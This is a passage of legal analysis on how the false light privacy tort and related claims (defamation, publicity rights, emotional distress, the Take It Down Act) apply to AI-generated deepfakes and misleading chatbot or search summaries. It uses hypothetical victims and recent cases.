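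An internal document could change that. If engineers had reported before launch that the tool tended to present whistle-blowers as suspects, and managers had released it without a fix, the doctor could argue that the managers had serious doubts about this kind of answer. The managers would reply that they had never heard of him and believed that most answers were fair. A court that requires knowledge of the particular statement would agree with them, but one that looks at the publicity as a whole might not, because the managers would have known that the tool would misrepresent some whistle-blowers.

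Without such a document, his claim depends on a letter he hasn't yet sent. Once the company has the screenshot and the prosecutors' confirmation, it knows about the problem, and each later misleading answer counts against it. He should keep asking the tool the same question, on different days and from accounts that aren't his, and save every reply.

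## Whether the depiction is highly offensive

Even if the search company ignores the doctor's letter and the tool keeps giving people the misleading summary, he must still show that the false impression would be highly offensive to a reasonable person in his position. That should be easy, because almost anyone who had reported a fraud would be outraged to be taken for one of the culprits. The senator in the embrace video would struggle to show this. The woman in the swimsuit image has a more unusual problem, because her offense may have nothing to do with what viewers believe.

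### How serious the misrepresentation must be

The requirement of a major misrepresentation of someone's character, history, activities or beliefs comes from comment c to section 652E, which the Ohio Supreme Court quoted at length in *Welling v. Weinfeld* (2007). That list is broad, so most arguments are about how offended a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position would be.

A reasonable person in the plaintiff's position shares the plaintiff's circumstances but not any unusual sensitivity. Many people wouldn't mind a newsletter reporting that they had accepted Jesus, but Edith Rapp, who was Jewish, had good reason to, though Florida, where she sued, doesn't recognize false light. In *West v. Media General Convergence* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court relied on the same distinction to answer a television station's warning that the tort would lead to needless lawsuits, some of them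 over compliments. The court said that a hypersensitive plaintiff can't recover for a misstatement that isn't seriously offensive.

Colorado's highest court rejected the tort, but it described portrayals that can be highly offensive without being defamatory, and the Ohio judges repeated its description. Some invent intimate details, such as that a person is destitute, has a terminal illness or was a victim of sexual harassment. Others make people look better than they are. An image generator can produce the first kind, for example by showing a healthy man in a hospice bed.

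The Colorado justices still thought the standard too unstable to use, because what offended people in 1962 might not offend them in 2002, and what counts as offensive might vary from place to place. The Ohio Supreme Court replied that it saw no sign of courts being overwhelmed by claims over hurt feelings in states that allowed them. It also required that the defendant know of the falsehood or be reckless about it, even when the plaintiff is a private person, partly because an editor is less likely to notice a falsehood that offends without being libellous. That reason applies more strongly to a company whose filters screen for nudity and violence and can't detect that a particular man isn't ill.

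### Why the maker's motive doesn't matter

Section 652E of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) requires the false light to be highly offensive. For intrusion on seclusion, the Restatement instead requires the intrusion, which is something a person does, to be highly offensive. In *The Offensiveness Torts*, Abraham and White (2023) identify offensive battery, intrusion and the disclosure of private facts, but not false light, as the three torts that depend on offensive behaviour by the defendant.

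A jury can therefore find a false light highly offensive without deciding that anybody behaved badly. The clinic summary makes an honest man look like a fraudster whether a jealous colleague wrote it or a model generated it with no purpose. Similarly, a trivial error does not become serious because someone made it out of spite.

Defendants could cite a sentence in comment c that limits the rule to cases where the defendant "knows" that the plaintiff would be justified in feeling seriously offended. Read literally, it would protect the search company, since nobody there had heard of the doctor. But section 652E contains no such condition, and the Ohio judges, after quoting the sentence, described the fault requirement as knowledge or recklessness about the falsity and the false light. The sentence probably excludes only plaintiffs whose sensitivities nobody could guess. In any case, it stops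 protecting the company once somebody there has read the doctor's letter, because anyone can see why a whistle-blower would object to looking like a suspect.

### Flattering portrayals

The actress Olivia de Havilland sued over *Feud: Bette and Joan*, a television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for less than 17 of the series' 392 minutes. De Havilland objected to an invented interview at the 1978 Academy Awards, a joke that Frank Sinatra must have drunk all the alcohol in his dressing room, and two lines in which her character used the word "bitch", one of them about her sister. The real de Havilland had called her sister "Dragon Lady".

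In *de Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), the trial judge let Olivia de Havilland's false light claim go ahead because viewers might take her for a vulgar gossip. The California Court of Appeal watched the whole series and reversed. The judges doubted that viewers would take a docudrama as entirely factual. They held that even if viewers did, the portrayal was "overwhelmingly positive" and could not highly offend a reasonable person. They decided this as a matter of law, so no jury heard the claim. The series had de Havilland call her sister a "bitch", and the judges thought this would leave viewers with much the same impression as "Dragon Lady", the term she had actually used. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

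The result seems right, but part of the reasoning is too narrow. The judges asked whether the interview or the Sinatra joke would expose de Havilland to "hatred, contempt, ridicule, or obloquy", which is the test for libel. They took the phrase from earlier California decisions, including one in which a woman lost on this point after a boxer told his followers that he had left her because she had an abortion. A fake swimsuit picture may not expose a woman to contempt either. If the libel test were the only one, false light would protect nothing that defamation doesn't. Yet the same opinion quotes the California Supreme Court's statement that a false light plaintiff need not have been defamed.

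Half a century earlier, another flattering portrait, Milton Shapiro's children's biography *The Warren Spahn Story*, had cost its publisher $10,000. It credited Spahn, a famous baseball pitcher, with a Bronze Star and described him racing "into the teeth of the enemy barrage". Shapiro invented dialogue, thoughts and whole incidents, and never interviewed Spahn, his family or any player who knew him. He kept the medal in the book although the Army had told him that Spahn hadn't earned one in combat, while warning that its records might not be perfectly accurate. Spahn complained, in words Justice Markowitz quoted at trial, that the story was designed to "thrill, adventurize, amuse and inspire" its readers.

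Spahn sued under New York's privacy statute. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals ruled for him, reasoning that the law protects factual reporting about newsworthy people but not fiction presented as their biography. The US Supreme Court sent the case back after *Time v. Hill*. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc* (1967), the Court of Appeals required proof of substantial falsification and of knowledge or recklessness, found both, and upheld the damages and the ban on the book by four votes to two.

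Shapiro's good intentions didn't help him. The publisher argued that children's biographies need lively dialogue to compete with television, but the majority was not persuaded. The two dissenters would have denied recovery to a public figure over fiction that neither hurt him nor was meant to.

The Spahn decision is a weaker precedent for false light than it looks, because the New York statute doesn't require offensiveness. It establishes that a flattering invention can be a legal wrong, but leaves open whether a reasonable person would find one highly offensive. Courts elsewhere have a reason to find a false medal highly offensive, since people who served with Spahn might suppose that he had claimed it himself. Shapiro's book also invented details throughout its account of Spahn's childhood, marriage and war service, whereas the character based on de Havilland spoke a few made-up lines in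 a story about other people. A chatbot asked for an inspiring biography of a living athlete could easily produce something closer to Shapiro's book.

### Which deepfakes people judge worst

Comment c refers to offence that would be justified "in the eyes of the community", so evidence of what the community thinks is more directly relevant here than it is to what a depiction means. The most useful research is Kugler and Pace's *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), which reports three studies of American attitudes. In the main study, a representative sample of adults judged non-consensual pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted to criminalise them. Labelling such a video as fictional didn't make it seem less wrong.

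By contrast, people thought other deepfakes were substantially less wrongful if they carried a label or if they didn't show inherently defamatory conduct such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, people judged that making and sharing a pornographic deepfake was as harmful as sharing a real intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports an Ipsos survey in which 84 per cent of respondents agreed that the law or other rules should protect people from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. The result doesn't distinguish humiliating fakes from silly ones, and the question was about permission, not deception.

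A plaintiff's lawyer could cite the first set of findings against a defendant who argues that everyone knows the internet is full of fakes and nobody minds. But Kugler and Pace's participants judged how wrong it was to make a video, while the legal question is how offensive it would be for viewers to believe what the video suggests. A label can change the answer to the legal question without changing how wrong people think it was to make the video.

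### Goldberg and Zipursky's narrower tort

Goldberg and Zipursky (2024), in *A Tort for the Digital Age*, argue that the closest relative of false light is the public disclosure of private facts, although most critics treat it as defamation with the safeguards removed. Like the disclosure tort, they say, false light should cover only highly offensive images or messages that reach the public widely and concern matters that are private and not newsworthy. They borrow the reason from Melville Nimmer, a law professor who criticised *Time v. Hill* in 1968. If someone can sue over an accurate account of a private matter because it humiliates them, they should be no worse off when the account is false.

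On this view, deepfakes are close to the ideal case. Publishing a real nude photograph of a private woman without her consent would normally support a private-facts claim. It would be strange if the publisher could escape liability by using a fake that viewers take for real and that invades the same part of her life.

The comparison also explains why an ordinary correction is a poor remedy. The Tennessee and Ohio courts both adopted a passage by the scholar Thomas Emerson, who observed that a person whose reputation is attacked can argue back in public, while a person whose privacy is invaded makes the injury worse by doing so. For example, a man wrongly accused of fraud can publish the documents that clear him, but a woman who announces that the pictures aren't of her sends more people to look for them.

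Goldberg and Zipursky's limit would also answer much of the criticism of the tort. False accusations of crime would be handled as defamation, with its usual protections for speakers, and most news reporting would fall outside false light. But the limit isn't in the Restatement, whose private-facts section excludes matters of legitimate public concern while section 652E, on false light, does not. The claims in several of the Restatement's illustrations would fail under the limit. The renowned poet's published work isn't private, and neither is a petition nominating someone for office. The claim of the girl whose photograph illustrated an article on careless pedestrians would also be in doubt, because her accident had been in the newspaper and road safety is a matter of public concern.

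Newsworthiness is also hard to judge when the matter is false. For a true secret, a court can ask whether the public has a legitimate interest in knowing it. The public has no such interest in a teacher's arrest that never happened, so the court would have to ask whether the arrest would be news if it had happened. Under that test, a liar would benefit from inventing something serious. This is tolerable as long as defamation covers serious lies, which it usually does.

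The limit depends on subject matter, so politicians wouldn't lose all protection. The New York judges drew a similar line in 1966, saying that Spahn had hardly any right to privacy in his professional career but had not lost it everywhere. A sexual fake of the senator would concern her private life. But if it showed her with a lobbyist whose bill she had just supported, the defendant would argue that the affair would be news if true, and that argument would be hard to dismiss.

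Schwartz proposed a different narrowing in 1991. He would remove false light from cases where the falsehood is obviously disparaging, because defamation already covers those, and keep it for falsehoods that are highly offensive for some other reason. His rule and Goldberg and Zipursky's would treat most of the invented depictions the same way. Schwartz's would leave the clinic summary and the handcuffs image to defamation, and Goldberg and Zipursky's probably would too. Both would keep an unlabelled swimsuit image within false light. They differ on the senator, because Schwartz's rule doesn't exclude politics.

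Neither proposal binds a court. California comes closest to the first, because Judge Phillips limited false light to private life when she dismissed Nona Gaprindashvili's false light claim. Ohio's version of the tort has no such limit.

### Offence without deception

A clearly labelled sexual image can humiliate its subject without deceiving anyone. The hardest question about this element is whether such an image can be false light, and the argument that it can has real support.

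George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, develops this argument for defamation. She contends that calling a sexual video "fake" tells viewers only how it was made and doesn't change its meaning, because its realism gives the woman no room to disavow what they see. Her leading example is Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. In 2018 a fake pornographic video of Ayyub spread through WhatsApp and Twitter. Strangers asked her rates for sex, she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and she says she has censored herself since. George also mentions a woman who lost her job after her employer saw a fake video. The survey result about labels is consistent with George's argument. The Arizona court held that false light exists to compensate distress, and the woman's distress doesn't depend on whether viewers have read a notice that the video is fake.

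These examples are strong evidence of the effects of unlabelled fakes, but they don't show how a label would change those effects. The men who wrote to Ayyub about her rates seem to have believed the video, or at least pretended to, and an employer may dismiss someone over a fake it takes for real.

The text of section 652E is a more serious obstacle. It requires the false light to be highly offensive, not the picture itself. If viewers believe nothing false about the woman, there is no false light for a jury to find offensive, however vile the picture is. Comment c likewise concerns the seriousness of a misrepresentation. A court that ignored this requirement would also weaken the protection for satire, because a realistic video of two politicians embracing is no easier for them to disavow than a realistic sexual video.

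The reason for confining the exception to sexual images would be that the woman never agreed to appear in one, which is a complaint about consent. Aasha Shaik, one of the writers George disagrees with, objects that a defamation claim misses "the actual point, which is the violation of consent". Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* also lists loss of control first among the harms, ahead of damage to reputation and the shame of ostracism, and a person can lose control of her image without anyone being misled.

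Kugler and Pace drew the same conclusion from their own data. They argue that the law should treat pornographic deepfakes like real intimate images published without consent, and leave other deepfakes to defamation law. That seems the better reading of the evidence. If labeling a pornographic deepfake as fake doesn't make it any less wrong, then the wrong doesn't depend on falsehood, and a tort built on falsehood is a poor fit. Judges will feel pressure to stretch the tort when the pictures are bad enough and the woman has no other claim, but they should instead acknowledge that she has suffered a serious injury of another kind.

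### The four depictions

The teacher should easily meet the "highly offensive" standard. An arrest that never happened is a major misrepresentation of her history, and parents and employers care whether a teacher has been in trouble with the police. The neighbour could say that police arrest innocent people, but the false impression would still be harmful. The neighbour could also say that the post was a joke, but that concerns motive rather than how offensive the depiction is.

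The doctor's case is at least as strong, since the summary presents him as taking part in the crime he exposed. A calm false accusation is no less offensive than an angry one, and many readers would find it more believable, so the summary's neutral tone is a weak defense if the company raises it. If some of the misleading versions suggested only that he was slow to notice the fraud, a jury might find those offensive too, though a judge could consider them too mild to be highly offensive.

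The swimsuit image raises the question only if someone has removed the label, so viewers believe a private woman posed for a revealing picture and let strangers see it. The defendant will say that people wear swimsuits on public beaches. She can answer that choosing to be seen at the beach is different from appearing to offer herself to an online audience, and that Jeannie Braun recovered over a picture that became offensive only when *Chic* printed it. A teacher or a member of a strict religious community would have a stronger argument. A judge should leave the question to a jury. The survey findings on pornographic deepfakes would help her only indirectly, because a swimsuit picture falls between the two categories that participants judged.

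The senator's claim is the weakest. A warm embrace is friendly, and *de Havilland* is good authority for dismissing a claim over a portrayal that makes its subject look kind. Her best argument comes from the Restatement's petition example, in which someone was linked to the wrong political allegiance but not to anything shameful. A friendly image can also be used to attack a politician. Goodyear mentions fake images of Donald Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many of Trump's supporters blamed for pandemic restrictions. Ron DeSantis's campaign used them against Trump in 2023, presumably because it expected Republican voters to dislike seeing the two men embrace.

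Politicians embrace opponents at funerals, inaugurations and bill signings, and a reasonable senator expects voters to make little of it. Most judges would probably hold that an AI-generated video of a senator hugging a rival once isn't highly offensive, whether or not viewers believed it. The answer could change if the rival had just been convicted of assaulting a member of her staff. A believable video of the hug would then misrepresent her character, and few people would think her oversensitive for suing.

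## Other claims and remedies when false light falls short

If the teacher proves every element of false light in Ohio, the court will award her money, but it may have little power to stop the handcuffs image from spreading. The doctor would probably give up any damages for a guarantee that the search tool will stop misleading his patients, but no court is likely to give him one. The woman in the swimsuit image probably can't win on false light, so she needs another claim. Lawyers therefore compare the remedies each claim offers as well as the elements it requires.

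### Damages

Section 652H of the Second Restatement lets a privacy plaintiff recover for the harm to the privacy interest itself, for mental distress of a kind such an invasion normally causes, and for specific losses such as wages. The teacher could seek damages for her humiliation and, if the school suspended her, for lost pay. She would have to prove the distress, usually through her own testimony and that of people who saw her at the time.

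Punitive damages are harder to get, even for a plaintiff who has proved the defendant knew of the falsehood. In *Cantrell*, the trial judge kept punitive damages from the jury because he saw no evidence of malice in the ordinary sense. The Supreme Court distinguished this malice, which concerns the defendant's attitude to the plaintiff's privacy, from actual malice, which concerns the defendant's attitude to the truth. So the neighbour's motive, which doesn't affect whether the picture is highly offensive, could affect how much she pays. A company can have a motive only through its people, and California, for example, requires proof that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the malice or approved it. A model's output can't meet that test, but a senior manager's decision to ignore the doctor's letter might.

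Under section 652I, only the living person depicted can sue for false light, so relatives have no claim over a fake of someone who has already died. If the teacher died during her lawsuit, Ohio's survival statute would determine whether her estate could continue it, and states differ on this.

The right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their identity, sometimes lasts longer than a false light claim. In October 2025, OpenAI paused AI videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in its Sora app after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. The estate had no false light claim, but Georgia's highest court had held in 1982, in a dispute over plastic busts of King, that the right of publicity survives death.

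### Why courts rarely order anyone to stop

American courts are reluctant to forbid speech in advance (a "prior restraint"), though they have become slightly more willing to do so when a trial has already found the speech unlawful. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an order forbidding a woman to repeat defamatory statements about a bar near her home. The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), holding that a judge may order someone to delete posts found to be defamatory but may not forbid similar statements in the future. Both were defamation cases, but the same constitutional concern applies to false light.

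Relief before trial is even rarer. A film-maker paid the actress Cindy Lee Garcia $500 for a small part in *Innocence of Muslims*, then dubbed over her five-second appearance so that she seemed to insult the prophet Muhammad. She received death threats after the trailer went up on YouTube. In 2012 she sued in Los Angeles for false light, among other claims, and the judge refused an immediate order against the film. She then brought a copyright claim in federal court, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2015 because she had no copyright in her performance. Goodyear expects most people in deepfakes to face the same obstacle, since they seldom own the pictures that the software worked from.

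An order about the handcuffs image would at least be easy to write after a trial, because one person posted one picture, but it wouldn't bind the social network. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from an order to remove reviews that a judge had already found defamatory. Some networks remove such material voluntarily when they see a judgment.

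The doctor wants an order covering answers the search tool hasn't generated yet. A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and the tool rarely words its answer the same way twice. An order against "misleading answers" would leave the company unsure which answers were forbidden. An order against every answer about him would be clear, but it would also suppress accurate information about a fraud investigation and affect anyone who shares his name. A more targeted order would require the tool to mention that he reported the fraud whenever it describes the case, but compelling speech raises its own First Amendment problems. The company could agree to this requirement in a settlement, so that no judge would have to justify it.

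Blocking a name would not protect the woman in the swimsuit image, because the user supplied a photograph. An order to block images of her would require the company to store a template of her face, which she may not want and which biometric privacy laws in states such as Illinois and Texas regulate. An order to block every request to undress a real person would be technically simpler, since the software needn't identify her, but it would reach far beyond her own injury. Neither order would affect people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

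### Appropriation and the right of publicity

The appropriation tort covers using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit without consent. Many courts treat it as identical to the right of publicity. In *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026), the law professor Jennifer Rothman finds that almost every state recognises such a claim and that none has rejected it for living people. Texans and Minnesotans, who have no false light claim, can therefore still sue for appropriation. The claim doesn't require falsity, so the label on the swimsuit image doesn't defeat it.

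The main obstacle to an appropriation claim is showing that the defendant benefited in the way the law requires. California's common law asks whether the defendant used the plaintiff's identity for its "advantage, commercially or otherwise". California's statute covers only products and advertising, but it offers minimum damages and legal fees, which the legislature added in 1971 so that ordinary people could afford to sue. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade. A user who has a woman's photo altered for his own amusement gains an advantage under California's common law but probably falls outside both statutes. The company that runs the chatbot is a better target because it sells subscriptions to the tool.

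Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person hasn't authorised it, can be liable even if nothing is advertised or sold. The act also covers supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness without permission. Its exception for films and other audiovisual works has a limit that resembles false light. A work loses the exception if its maker intends it to create a "false impression" that the person really took part in the recording and it does create that impression.

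A publicity claim may also succeed against the host, which a false light claim almost never can. Section 230 doesn't apply to intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found a photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. In 2021 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let her publicity claim against Facebook proceed. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, so the same claim would fail in California.

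Copyright can work against the person depicted. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a singer couldn't use her publicity right to stop a record company from licensing her old recording for a new song. X's terms let the company adapt and modify what users upload. Rothman is concerned that such permissions could make a fake legally "authorised" even if its subject never approved it. That argument is weaker against a false light claim, because permission to reuse a photograph doesn't cover misleading people about the person in it.

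### Emotional distress

Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress. It does not require publicity or falsity. If the woman's former husband used the chatbot to make the swimsuit image and sent it only to her, false light and defamation would both fail because no one else saw it, but this claim might not.

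Intentional infliction of emotional distress is a difficult claim because the conduct must be "outrageous". In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court affirmed a decision setting aside a father's multimillion-dollar award against a church that had picketed his son's military funeral. It reasoned that the signs mostly addressed public issues and that a jury's sense of outrage was too subjective a basis for punishing such speech. Goodyear notes that many deepfakes hurt people without meeting the outrageousness standard. But *Snyder* also left speech on private matters with weaker constitutional protection, which helps a private woman. The company is the wrong defendant for this claim unless somebody there knew about her or had ignored an obvious pattern of similar images.

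### The Take It Down Act and the state statutes

The federal Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent, including computer-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, and the victim gets no damages. For someone whose fake nude picture is spreading, quick removal may help more than anything a tort suit could produce.

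The definition includes only exposed intimate parts and sexual conduct. A revealing swimsuit normally covers those parts, so the swimsuit image probably falls outside the Act, as the three other test cases plainly do. Goodyear doubts that the removal rule will survive a constitutional challenge. The rule has no exception for parody or matters of public concern and no procedure for the person who posted the image to object, and its deadline is short enough to push platforms towards removing content automatically.

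States passed 122 deepfake laws between January 2023 and May 2025, according to a count that Rothman cites. Most of them concern sexual images or elections. California lets people sue over sexual fakes whether or not anybody is deceived, and in October 2025 it raised the maximum statutory damages for malicious ones to $250,000. The statute covers nudity and sexual conduct, which may be why the Grok plaintiffs in San José, the first of whom was shown in a bikini, didn't rely on it. New Hampshire's law is broader in one respect, making it a felony to knowingly create or distribute a deepfake in order to cause financial or reputational harm. That would fit the handcuffs image if the neighbour lived there.

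Another 2025 California statute bars defendants in any claim, including false light, from arguing that an AI tool caused the harm autonomously. The search company could still argue that nobody knew about the doctor, because that defence concerns the company's state of mind rather than the tool's autonomy.

The DEFIANCE Act would let people depicted in sexual digital forgeries sue for damages, which the Take It Down Act does not let them do. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok, but it still needed House approval. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in both chambers in April 2025, would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It was still a bill when Rothman published her article.

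| Claim | What it requires | Which test cases it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation by implication | False meaning that harms reputation; fault | Handcuffs image, clinic summary |
| Appropriation or publicity | Use of identity without consent, for the defendant's benefit; often a commercial one | Swimsuit image; handcuffs image doubtful |
| Emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, intent or recklessness, severe distress | Swimsuit and handcuffs images, mainly against the user |
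| Product defect | Unsafe design that causes the injury | Swimsuit image |
| Take It Down Act | Nude or sexual image published without consent | None as described |
| State deepfake statutes | Usually sexual or election content | Handcuffs image in a few states; embrace video only near an election, if unlabelled |

Of the claims in the table, only defamation by implication helps the doctor, because nobody used the doctor's likeness. Satire and labelling would protect the embrace video against almost all of these claims.

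### How plaintiffs choose

The depiction at issue in LeBron James's lawsuit would have supported a plausible false light claim. In November 2026, Bron, an app for researching sports bets, ran an advertisement showing an AI figure scrolling through the app in a locker room. The figure had James's tattoos, voice and number 23 jersey. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) quotes his complaint as alleging that the advertisement "falsely communicates" that he bets, or considers betting, on NBA games, which the league forbids its players to do. Viewers can infer this from the picture without anyone in the advertisement saying it. According to the complaint, the advertisement drew about a million views, helped by reposts.

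James sued the app's maker, PlayVision, and its two founders in federal court in Manhattan on 17 November. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) describes claims for violations of his publicity rights and trademarks. Neither report mentions a false light claim. New York doesn't recognise the tort, but a court there might look to the law of James's home state. He now plays in Pennsylvania, which does recognise it.

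The remedies probably explain the choice better. James wants the fair market value of the use of his name, the money the defendants made, punitive damages and an order against using the name. His endorsements usually bring in tens of millions of dollars, and he has an exclusive agreement with the prediction market Polymarket. False light would compensate him for distress, which is a small part of what he says he lost. A judge will also find it easier to stop a company from advertising under his name than to restrain ordinary speech. Even so, Inquisitr reports that copies posted by other people were still online after PlayVision received his lawyers' letter and took the advertisement off its own accounts.

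Less famous plaintiffs also prefer publicity claims when a company has used them to sell something. Two voice actors sued the AI company Lovo for selling clones of their voices, made from recordings they say they supplied for limited purposes. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their claims under the state's privacy statute proceed and dismissed their trademark claims. The creator who says the underwear company EBY turned her into a partly nude AI figure is in a similar position, and because she worked as its brand ambassador, the two sides will probably argue about what she agreed to. The band No Doubt faced that argument after it licensed its members' likenesses for a video game, which then let players make the band's avatars perform other artists' songs. A court let the band's publicity claim continue because the use went beyond the contract.

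Lawyers for the people suing over Grok have brought many claims, prominently including product defects, to reduce the risk of relying on any one, because their clients aren't complaining about lost endorsements. Neither the San José complaint nor Ashley St. Clair's depends on a tort that might be unavailable if the court applies another state's law.

### Proposals for a right based on dignity

Goodyear would fill much of the gap with a broader right of publicity. He points out that the right grew out of the same concerns about cameras and the press that moved Warren and Brandeis, and at first protected people's dignity as well as their earnings. Courts have since treated it as intellectual property. In a database search, he found 227 cases that discussed publicity and intellectual property together, and only 11 used the word "dignity".

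He proposes that courts drop the requirement of a commercial use and ask only whether the defendant gained some advantage, which could be sexual gratification or revenge. He also wants them to keep treating the right as intellectual property, so that Section 230 wouldn't protect hosts. A host would then be liable if it knew about a particular unlawful fake and left it up, which has been the rule for counterfeit goods since a 2010 ruling on Tiffany jewellery sold through eBay.

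Rothman also wants to protect people who have no commercial value to lose, but she puts more weight on deception. She would ask whether the person depicted authorised the fake, and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is a real recording. A fake that is authorised and openly artificial should be lawful. But a fake that a record company authorised under an old contract may harm the singer as much as a forgery. She therefore criticises bills such as the NO FAKES Act for letting representatives approve a replica without consulting the person it depicts. False light avoids this problem because the claim is personal, so a record company or an estate can't own it, but the same rule also ends the claim at death.

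The free-speech objection to a broad likeness right is serious. False light covers only falsehoods that the defendant knew of or recklessly disregarded. A likeness right that requires neither falsity nor commercial use could in principle cover a documentary, a caricature or the embrace video. Eugene Volokh has argued that publicity rights shouldn't restrict films, novels or songs at all, and the law professor Rebecca Tushnet has argued that celebrities shouldn't have general control over information about themselves. Hosts might also remove anything a politician complained about, and people already misuse copyright notices to get material removed.

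Goodyear replies that publicity law already balances these interests. Courts have protected cards that caricatured baseball players and refused to protect T-shirts with a plain drawing of the Three Stooges. Several state supreme courts have also upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, partly because such images concern private matters. He would let people contest the removal of fakes they posted, and he expects public exposure to embarrass those who file false complaints.

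This reply is convincing for sexual images, since a court can protect the woman without judging anybody's politics, but it is weaker for everything else. By Goodyear's own count, courts use at least five tests to balance publicity rights against speech, which is no more predictable than the offensiveness standard that led Colorado to reject false light. A host facing a complaint about the embrace video would have to guess which test applied, and it would be easier to remove the video. Rothman's question about deception protects satirists better, because a label would usually settle whether a work deceives. She accepts that some unauthorised fakes should stay lawful, particularly when they deceive nobody and comment on politics.

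### What only false light covers

Suppose a man left a strict church twenty years ago, and his cousin posts a realistic, unlabelled AI video of him singing in its choir last Sunday. Friends believe he has gone back. The video isn't sexual, advertises nothing and doesn't involve an election. Most people wouldn't think less of a man for singing in church, and a court would probably not find the cousin's conduct outrageous. Yet the video attributes to him a faith he rejected, much as Bruce Rapp's newsletter did to his stepmother. A video that falsely showed him as a friend of the man who abused his sister could hurt him as badly without accusing him of anything.

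False light was designed for this injury, but other claims increasingly cover it when the depiction is a picture. Tennessee's statute would probably cover the choir video, and a court might allow an appropriation claim in California if it read "advantage" as broadly as Goodyear does.

The man would have fewer claims if the depiction were text. A search tool could accurately tell thousands of people that he attended a funeral at the church in March, gave money for its roof in April and met the pastor in May. Readers would conclude that he had rejoined. Appropriation law doesn't forbid the tool from using his name just to answer questions about him. Nothing in the answer is defamatory, and the laws on deepfakes don't apply because it doesn't forge his face or voice. Once the company has ignored his evidence that the funeral was his mother's, false light is the only claim that fits. In Texas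 or Florida, he would almost certainly have no claim.
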